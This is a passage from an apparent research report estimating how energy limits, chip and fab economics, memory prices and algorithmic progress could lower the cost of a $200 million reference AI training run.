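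For eight-bit arithmetic, Frank and Edwards put the practical limit near the energy the human brain uses when one synapse fires, which they very roughly estimate at 29 femtojoules. The bound from Ho and colleagues, converted to eight bits, is 0.85 femtojoules, which is 34 times lower and a bigger difference than their margin of error comfortably allows. Frank and Edwards's figure is probably the better guide to what chips will achieve in the next 15 years, since it follows manufacturers' plans. It is less convincing as a limit on how far CMOS could ever go, because a roadmap to 2037 does not show what is physically impossible.

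### Beyond CMOS

A different technology could in principle approach Landauer's limit. Forethought converts the limit into operations per joule by estimating how many bits an operation erases. An eight-bit operation turns two eight-bit numbers into one, so it loses about eight bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to ten. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 25,000 times more than CMOS could perform at the same precision.

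Ten erasures is a low count, because an ordinary eight-bit multiplier has more than a hundred gates and discards information at nearly every one. The heat from each erasure also approaches kT ln 2 only when the erasure is slow, and a reliable bit needs a higher energy barrier. A machine that erased bits in the ordinary way would therefore probably use at least ten times as much energy as Forethought's figure.

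The true minimum could also be far lower. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) calculates a Landauer limit of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for one token of a language model's output, counting only the roughly 12 bits in the token itself. Producing the token takes about 10¹² operations. If each operation erased ten bits, the minimum would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, almost a trillion times more. The lower figure assumes that none of the intermediate steps needs to erase anything. Landauer's principle doesn't rule this out, because it sets a minimum energy for each erased bit but not how many bits a computation has to erase.

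Cooling lowers the limit, kT ln 2, by reducing *T*, but the limit still applies. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) describes a memory bit made of a tiny magnetic whirlpool in a superconductor at 4.2 kelvin. Moving the whirlpool back and forth between two positions took as little as four times the Landauer limit for that temperature. This motion did not erase the bit, but in the paper's simulations, erasing it took energy within a factor of ten of the limit.

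A refrigerator then has to carry the heat away. Even a perfect one would release 71 joules into a room at 300 kelvin for every joule of heat it removed at 4.2 kelvin. The limit is also 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at 300, so a perfect refrigerator would exactly cancel the saving, and real ones are less efficient. In *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, Amir (2026) notes that cooling considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The same correction applies to the superconducting logic that Johnson (2026) describes, which uses about 10⁻²¹ joules per bit operation but runs at 4 kelvin.

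### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit would not apply to a computer that never erased information. Such a computer could keep the intermediate results of a calculation, copy out the answer, and run the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. DeBenedictis and colleagues note that reversible operations can carry out any computation, though usually with extra steps.

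To save energy in practice, such a computer also has to move charge differently. A conventional gate connects a wire to a fixed voltage, and the sudden rush of current wastes ½CV² as heat, where *C* is now the capacitance of the whole wire. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the charge to the power supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the energy it loses as

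E = (RC/T) × CV²

where *R* is the resistance and *T* now stands for the time over which the voltage rises. If *T* is 100 times RC, the loss is 50 times smaller than in a conventional gate. Taking twice as long halves the loss again.

This works only if the circuit erases nothing. Charge can flow back to the supply only along a path that depends on the information in the circuit, and once that information is gone, the circuit has to dissipate the charge's energy as heat. Erasing a bit then uses about as much energy as ordinary CMOS switching, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversibility is therefore useful long before chips approach that limit.

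Leakage limits the savings, because a slower circuit has more time to leak. The loss from charging falls in proportion to 1/T while the loss from leakage grows with *T*, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal. Preliminary models by Frank and Edwards that account for leakage suggest that adiabatic CMOS could be up to about 400 times more efficient than conventional CMOS, but only in chips that run slowly at very low power.

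Slowness is a serious problem for AI training. Suppose a reversible chip used a tenth of the energy but ran at a tenth of the speed. Training the same model would take ten times as many chip-hours, which are the main expense. The $200 million reference run would save a few million dollars of electricity but need nearly $2 billion more in chip rental. Reversible circuits also typically carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Reversible chips would save money only if chips became so cheap that electricity was the larger cost, or if designers could stack many cool-running layers in one chip. Thornton expects reversible circuits to be better suited to highly repetitive arithmetic than to general-purpose processors. That arithmetic would include some of the work of AI chips.

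Working hardware is still at an early stage. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River that used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, at 500 megahertz, the chip's energy-recovery factor was 1.41 for an adder, which matches the 30% saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple to concentrate on the power supply, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still describes the company's chips as proofs of concept.

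About a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS test chips, but none has led to a commercial product, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026). Many of the chips worked as expected. DeBenedictis blames the lack of products on the inductors, the coils that store the returned energy between clock cycles. In every cycle, they have to absorb and return about as much energy as a conventional chip would use, and ordinary coils lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors would lose less. DeBenedictis estimates that one layer of them could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but an AI chip like the B200 would need hundreds.

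### The electricity bill

The reference run shows what these limits mean in money. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, it performs about 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 93 million kilowatt-hours.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $9.3 million, less than 5% of the $200 million total. Litowitz and colleagues give a typical US industrial price of 7 to 8 cents, which would lower the cost somewhat.

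| Energy efficiency | Useful FLOP per joule | Precision | Electricity for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, with cooling and idle time | 3 × 10¹¹ | 16-bit | $9.3 million |
| Practical CMOS limit (Frank and Edwards) | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8-bit | $79,000 |
| CMOS bound (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 16-bit | $9,600 |
| CMOS bound (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4-bit | $600 |
| Near Landauer's limit (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8-bit | 9 cents |

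The rows use different precisions, so part of the fall from $9.3 million to $600 comes from using lower-precision arithmetic. A four-bit operation also contributes less to training than a 16-bit one if rounding errors slow the model's learning. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the CMOS bound is $9,600. The lower four rows assume that the chips are never idle and that cooling takes no energy. If future data centres lost as much to idle time and cooling as the first row allows for, those rows' bills would be about five times as high, or roughly $45,000 for the 16-bit CMOS bound.

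Access to enough power could limit the number of builders even where its price does not. To finish in 29 days, the run on H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection that a government would probably notice. At the 16-bit CMOS bound, the same run would draw about 140 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. A run of this size would then no longer need a large, conspicuous data centre, and that safeguard would be lost.

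The same bound sets a ceiling for the largest developers. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's entire energy consumption could power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations on the best possible CMOS chips. That is a billion times as many operations as the reference run, so the largest developers could also scale up a great deal before reaching the energy limit.

Energy therefore sets a minimum cost for conventional computing, but that minimum is far too low to keep the number of builders small. Even if Frank and Edwards are right about CMOS and nobody replaces it, a small company could afford the electricity for the reference run. If electricity prices rose tenfold, that bill would be $790,000, still less than a hundredth of what the run costs today. If training on this scale remains expensive, it will be because of the price of the chips or the number of operations.

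## Can chips keep getting cheaper while factories get dearer?

Developers spend far more on chips and the equipment around them than on electricity. The factories that make the chips have become more expensive since the 1960s, yet a dollar buys vastly more computation than it did then. Whether both trends can continue depends on what makes up the price of a chip.

### What a chip costs to make

A chip factory, or fab, starts with silicon discs 300 millimetres across, called wafers. It prints circuits on them with light, a process called lithography, and then cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of the kind used in Nvidia's B200 costs $17,000. That price has to cover the building, machines, materials and wages, plus a profit for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on.

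A wafer fits about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, but defects ruin many of them. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 60% work, which gives 39 good dies per wafer at about $440 each. The B200 needs two, so its processor costs roughly $900. If only 40% worked, the pair would cost $1,300.

The processor is one of the cheaper parts. Somala, in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, gives the main items in this breakdown:

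| Part of the B200 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts, testing | $500 | 8% |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Packaging joins the stacks and the processor into one module. If a finished module fails its test, its parts cannot be recovered. This waste costs an estimated $420 to $1,700 per working chip.

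Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of about 80%. Its margin on complete servers is probably lower. The $6,400 production cost excludes research, design and software, which Nvidia pays for out of its gross margin. These costs hardly depend on how many chips it sells. If designing a chip cost $10 billion, that would add $2,000 per chip if Nvidia sold five million, but $200,000 per chip if it sold 50,000.

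The $6,400 also includes other companies' profits. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. If TSMC earned that average margin on the $17,000 wafer, the wafer would cost about $5,700 to make.

### The rising price of a factory

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early member of Intel's board, is the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) describes it as the lesser-known companion of Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The two are connected because smaller components require more precise machines and more manufacturing steps.

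Around 1970, a fab cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. A plant that TSMC may build in Texas would cost $22.6 billion, with about $14 billion for machines and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*. Construction would start in 2027 and production in 2031. TSMC has not yet decided to build it, and GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) notes that Arizona is an alternative.

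The rise from $4 million to $22.6 billion in 56 years is about twelve and a half doublings, or one every four and a half years. Adjusted for inflation, the cost doubled about every six years. Rock's law therefore somewhat overstates the rise, though fabs have also become larger.

Factories have become more expensive even for the same capacity. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for TSMC's N5 generation and costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, its newest. One reason is that manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. They carried over 60 to 70% of it at the last major transition, but the newest generations use a different transistor shape and deliver power from the back of the chip, which makes much of the older equipment obsolete.

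Lithography machines are a noticeable part of the cost of a chip factory. The most advanced type, High-NA EUV, costs more than $400 million per machine, according to a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE). But manufacturers don't have to buy the most expensive machines as soon as they are available. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when its chief executive expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*.

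### Cheaper computation from dearer transistors

For decades, each generation of chips made transistors cheaper. Bajarin argues that this decline had almost stopped before the newest generations and has now reversed. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16. He pieced together the inputs from incomplete data, and the A16 figure could plausibly be from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident about the direction than the exact figures.

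The B200 shows why more expensive transistors need not make computation more expensive. Its 208 billion transistors would cost about $1,100 at the N5 rate and $2,300 at the A16 rate, a difference of only about 3% of a $35,000 selling price.

A new chip can also do more with each transistor. For the arithmetic circuits,

cost per operation = cost per transistor × transistors per operation

if the chips run at the same speed. A multiplier for eight-bit numbers needs only about a quarter as many transistors as one for 16-bit numbers. If the cost of a transistor doubles while a designer switches from 16 bits to eight, each operation still costs half as much as before.

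The amount of computation a dollar buys has kept growing. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave an earlier, much lower estimate.

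The improvement came mostly from one generation of chips. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, took over the market. The H100's performance per dollar rose only about 8% a year, as its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The data cover just twelve quarters and contain a single large jump, so they are a weak basis for a forecast.

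Much of the longer-run gain comes from more powerful chips. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but performs roughly 200 times as well. Rahman attributes the growth in chip performance to more transistors, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Further gains came from low-precision number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

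Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same, so the 49% leaves out what a developer gains by switching to shorter numbers. Halving the length raises the score only if it more than doubles the speed, which smaller multipliers make possible. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 1.5 times the speed of its predecessor, the GB200, in four-bit arithmetic, but at about the same speed in eight-bit. On Epoch AI's measure the GB300 gives about a third more performance per dollar, but a developer who trains with eight-bit numbers would get none of that gain.

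These are purchase prices, and customers who rent chips have not benefited in the same way. In November 2026, renting a B200 still cost more per 16-bit operation than renting an H100.

### Which gains can run out

Lower precision has the clearest limit. Chips have already gone from 16 bits per number to four, and they can't go below one. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from four bits to one could at best give 16 times as many operations from the same transistors. The model might not learn at all with numbers that short.

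Single dies are also close to their maximum size. A lithography machine can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, so Nvidia built the B200 from two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Packaging several dies together gets around this limit. 张 reports that TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times the area of one exposure and is developing versions with nine and 14 times. But a package with twice as much silicon and memory also costs about twice as much to fill. Larger packages save time and energy in moving data, but they improve performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

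Better chip design could still bring substantial gains, perhaps tenfold for a chip like the H100, which has far more transistors per operation than a bare multiplier needs. Once designers have removed most of this overhead, further gains would have to come from cheaper transistors, which Bajarin's figures make doubtful, or from another technology.

Memory could become the bottleneck much sooner. If the B200's processor dies were free, the chip would still cost about $5,300 to make. Faster processors can lower the cost of computation only by doing more work with the same memory. To do that, they must use each number more often after fetching it from memory, which only some AI calculations allow.

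Hardware improvements alone would take about 29 years at 49% a year, or 44 years at 30%, to bring the cost of the $200 million reference run down to that of a $2,000 laptop. A tenfold gain from better design would sustain the faster rate for less than six years.

### Spreading the cost of a factory

Suppose a company spends $30 billion on a fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month and writes the cost off over five years. At full capacity, the fab processes three million wafers, so each carries $10,000 of the construction cost. With the B200's die size and a 60% yield, those wafers are enough for about 58 million chips. The cost per chip rises steeply if the fab makes fewer:

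| Chips made in five years | Construction cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 58 million (full capacity) | $510 |
| 10 million | $3,000 |
| 1 million | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | $300,000 |

A country that wanted 100,000 chips, enough to finish the reference run in a month, would pay $30 billion for the fab alone. It could buy that many B200s for $3.5 billion, at $35,000 each. Even if the country could match Nvidia's designs and TSMC's yields, a fab that made nothing else would have to produce about a million chips before making them cost less than buying them from Nvidia.

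Making more chips lowers the construction cost per chip only until the fab is full, because the company then has to build another one. Design and research costs per chip keep falling as volume grows. Historically, fitting more transistors on each wafer did more than higher volume to keep computation cheap despite expensive fabs. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, compared with 208 billion in the B200.

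High fixed costs do reduce the number of manufacturers. If the world needed 200,000 wafers a month of the newest generation, four fabs of this size could supply them all, so at most four companies could each fill one. There would probably be fewer, since each company also has to develop its own manufacturing process. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes TSMC's planned capacity for its newest chips, which equals that of two such fabs.

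An established manufacturer can also spend on a scale few newcomers could match. TSMC's capital spending for 2026 is $60 to $64 billion, and it is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of its usual four or five. Elon Musk's planned Terafab would be a new entrant, but TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of that plant's capacity. TSMC insists on operating any factory the two share. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC has become more open about the bargaining power its technology and scale give it.

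Fewer sellers can mean higher prices even when production costs do not rise. But Nvidia owns no leading fab and still has a larger margin than TSMC, so expensive factories cannot be the only source of market power. Designs and software that customers find hard to replace are also a source.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices can rise for a long time without a physical limit being the cause. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that October was the chip's nineteenth month in a row of record prices. The chip had not changed, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make almost all of the world's advanced memory, had all shifted production towards AI customers.

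The increase across the market was even larger. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold, although part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive products.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, accounted for 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 and 63% by the end of 2025. If its price rose 4.5-fold from the $15 per gigabyte in the B200 estimate, the chip would cost about $10,000 more to make. This case is hypothetical because large buyers negotiate their own contracts, but even they are paying more. Microsoft expects higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of its $190 billion capital budget for the 2026 financial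 year, according to Epoch AI. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that prices have also risen sharply for people who buy single graphics cards.

Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, and TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* (2026) describes very large new investments by Samsung and SK Hynix. But new fabs take years to build. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before late 2028. A company that sells memory has some interest in persuading customers to buy early, but *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources also expect tighter supply in 2027, though price growth had slowed sharply by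 the last quarter of 2026.

If Team Group's forecast is right, the shortage will have lasted more than three years. That is long enough to delay the spread of AI capabilities, but it does not set a lower limit on their cost. Memory makers produced similar chips for much less in 2024 and could do so again once they have enough factories.

### How production could become much cheaper

The strongest reason to expect lower chip prices is the size of today's margins. If competition forced Nvidia to sell the B200 at its production cost, the price would fall more than fivefold, from about $35,000 to $6,400, without any new technology. In practice, the price would fall less because it would also have to cover the cost of design.

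Google already avoids most of this markup by designing its own chips, called TPUs. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. The comparison favors Google because it prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of at a market price. Google recently began selling TPUs to other companies, which may get some of this advantage too.

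A B200 that cost $6,400 and ran continuously for five years would cost about 15 cents an hour, compared with $9.52 an hour to rent one. The reference run needs about 32 million hours on such chips, so the chips would cost under $5 million and the electricity about $6 million. Even if servers, networks, buildings and repairs tripled the total, the run would cost around $30 million instead of $200 million.

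An end to progress in chipmaking could lower prices further. Manufacturers now replace much of their equipment every few years to keep up with the newest generation. If no better generation were coming, a $30 billion fab could run for 20 years instead of five with only repairs, and the construction cost per wafer would fall from $10,000 to $2,500. Rock's law would also stop holding, since companies would have no reason to build more complex factories.

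Owners of old equipment do not have to pass on the savings, though. TSMC plans to raise its prices by up to 10% in 2027, on older generations of chips as well as new ones, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Prices fall toward costs only if buyers can switch to another manufacturer. With so few manufacturers, that fall could take a long time, although older generations are easier for a newcomer to copy.

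Used chips could also push prices down, because their owners have already paid for them. If a surplus drove the rental price of an H100 down to the cost of its electricity, about 13 cents an hour, the reference run would cost about $9 million. No such surplus has developed, because demand has grown along with supply.

There will eventually be many old chips. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that buyers acquired more than four million H100s and closely related H200s between 2023 and 2025. That would be enough for over 400 clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to complete the reference run in a little under ten months. Some chips will wear out, and small groups may struggle to house and cool the rest, but using them would not require a new fab.

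Automation might also make the factories cheaper, but replacing their workers would save little. The planned Texas plant would employ at least 2,099 people at an average of $133,000 a year, or about $280 million a year in wages. Five years of those wages come to only 6% of what the plant would cost to build. Large savings would require automating the companies that make the machines and their parts and construct the buildings. Rock's law is weak evidence against such savings, because it describes decades in which people did most of that work.

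### Who can make chips and who can buy them

Making leading AI chips takes tens of billions of dollars, several years, and skills that money alone does not quickly buy. As a result, production is spread unevenly across regions. TSMC's only project in Europe, for example, costs €10 billion in total and will not make AI chips (Stan, 2026, *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*).

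Buying or renting chips is much easier. A developer can rent enough for the $200 million run, and a smaller project can rent a few for a day. The chipmaker spreads the cost of its factory over all its customers, so each pays only a small part. Ten thousand organisations could use chips from the same three or four fabs.

The concentration of chipmaking can affect buyers if manufacturers or governments use it to restrict sales. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. It delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI's data. Expensive factories keep the number of chipmakers small, but without such restrictions they do little to limit how many groups can train a dangerous model.

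## How fast do better algorithms cut costs, and are the gains running out?

Cheaper chips alone would take decades to bring the $200 million reference run down to the price of a laptop, but better algorithms could do it much sooner. Estimates of how fast they reduce the operations needed range from 1.1-fold to 60-fold a year, and much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

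To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute models needed to reach it at different dates. If a level took 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 5 × 10²³ the next, algorithmic efficiency doubled. The fixed level can be a loss or a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the factor saved the compute efficiency gain, and notes that researchers often use it to define

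effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

After algorithmic efficiency doubles, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that many operations for the same result.

"Algorithm" here includes the design of the network, the rule that adjusts its parameters and the selection of training text. Some estimates also include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts.

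### Threefold or sixtyfold a year?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. At the central rate, better algorithms alone would cut the cost of the reference run to the price of a laptop in about 12 years.

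*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other figures that look similar, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The 7½-month figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from the prices of running open-weight models, so it applies to inference, not training.

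Recent models suggest a much faster decline in catch-up cost. This estimate tracks, over time, the least training compute any model had used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell about 16-fold a year at the median score, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to scores with more models. At these rates, the reference run would cost as much as a laptop in three to four years.

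Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how this can happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with about a tenth of the training compute. Part of its advantage came from reasoning, since the two models were about equally good before any post-training. The newer model was also more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer, and a measure of training compute doesn't include that added expense.

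The 60-fold figure is uncertain. Rates at individual scores run from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and a single compute-heavy model can distort them. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because choosing the model with the lowest estimate at each date tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Most ways of filtering the data still give between 10- and 100-fold a year, so threefold a year is probably too low an estimate of how fast catch-up costs fall.

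Distillation explains part of the difference. The 2024 estimate misses most of distillation's effect because it stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. But distillation cannot explain all of the difference. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares published model families and finds a gain of more than tenfold on one benchmark without distillation or synthetic data.

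The faster rate applies to a group that is copying an existing capability and can access a stronger model's outputs. Groups without that access would see slower progress, as would the leading developers, who have no stronger model to copy.

### Gains that depend on scale

Comparisons of published models can overstate algorithmic progress. Developers with the most computing power also tend to adopt the best methods, so gains from scale can be counted as gains from algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this would cut Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, a 22,000-fold gain over 11 years, by about a factor of ten. A tenth of that gain would be about twofold a year.

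Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead ran ablation experiments, training older types of network with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. They also compared two designs across a range of sizes: the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel and underlies nearly all current language models. They then extrapolated the results to the size of the largest training runs.

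Researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed 2,700-fold. Changes that help equally at every size contributed only the remaining 2.6-fold or so, which is about 1.09-fold a year. At that rate, the reference run would take about 130 years to become as cheap as a laptop. Some innovations also overlapped, so their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

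Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers. A method might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If the gain grows smoothly in between, it is

gain = 1.1 × (*C* ÷ 10²⁰)^0.112

where *C* is the compute of the run. Suppose researchers find five such methods and the gains multiply. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the combined gain is about 1,000-fold. A capability that used to need less compute benefits less:

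| FLOP needed before | FLOP needed with the five methods | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ | 1,000-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²³ | 200-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²² | 37-fold |
| 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7-fold |

The leading developer would measure a 1,000-fold improvement, but the cost of the reference run would fall only 200-fold, to $1 million. A second set of five methods with the same profile would cut the cost a further 29-fold, because the run would already be smaller, and a third would cut it ninefold. With these numbers, the savings would stop at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is roughly 30 hours on one H100 and costs about $90, far too little to prevent anyone from doing the run. Scale dependence could therefore slow or even stop the fall in the cost of an old capability while progress at the frontier continued.

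Davidson argues that scale dependence barely distorts the progress AI companies measure, because they probably compare methods every few months, when their training runs have grown only a little. That is reasonable for a company whose next run will be about as large as its last, but a group with a thousandth of the budget could still gain much less from the same methods.

Two other experiments suggest that small training runs have become considerably more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their loss. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods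 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Methods alone gave a 1.24-fold improvement a year, closer to the 1.09-fold that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found. Small builders seem to gain more from better datasets than from better network designs, and anyone can download a public dataset.

The second experiment is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises an analysis of the contest by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Training became 31 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. Because the contest measures time, the speedup includes programming that makes better use of the chips as well as methods that need fewer operations. The model has only 124 million parameters, and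 dozens of people optimised their code for this one target, so other small projects may not have improved as much.

All this makes 1.09-fold a year look too low as a general rate for small builders, though it may still be about right for the part of progress that comes from network design.

### Does each gain make the next one harder?

Researchers find easy improvements first. Tadepalli gives two examples that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. He describes the effect with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

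d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises. If β were 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology would halve the growth rate from the same research effort.

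With constant effort, progress keeps slowing but never stops, so diminishing returns of this kind do not set a floor on costs. In that example, *A* eventually grows with the square of time, so ten times as long gives 100 times the improvement.

Better algorithms may also increase research effort. If AI systems do the research, an algorithm that halves the computation each of them needs allows twice as many to run on the same chips. Tadepalli asks whether this effect can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The answer depends on what he calls the efficiency returns, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, because each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and slows if *r* is below one.

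He estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, for which he uses the number of staff at leading AI companies:

*r* = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both figures are log rates. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff grew about 2.4-fold. The 95% interval for *r* is 0.45 to 2.52.

To see what these values mean, suppose AI systems do essentially all the research, the number of chips is fixed, no effort is duplicated and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

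| Efficiency returns | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | 3,600 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 14 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 years |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter | 3 years |

Small errors can determine whether the estimate falls above or below one. If staff had grown 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, it would be 0.96. The two ends of the interval imply very different outcomes, but differences near one take a long time to matter. Returns of 0.9 and 1.07 both produce a 1,000-fold gain within 15 years.

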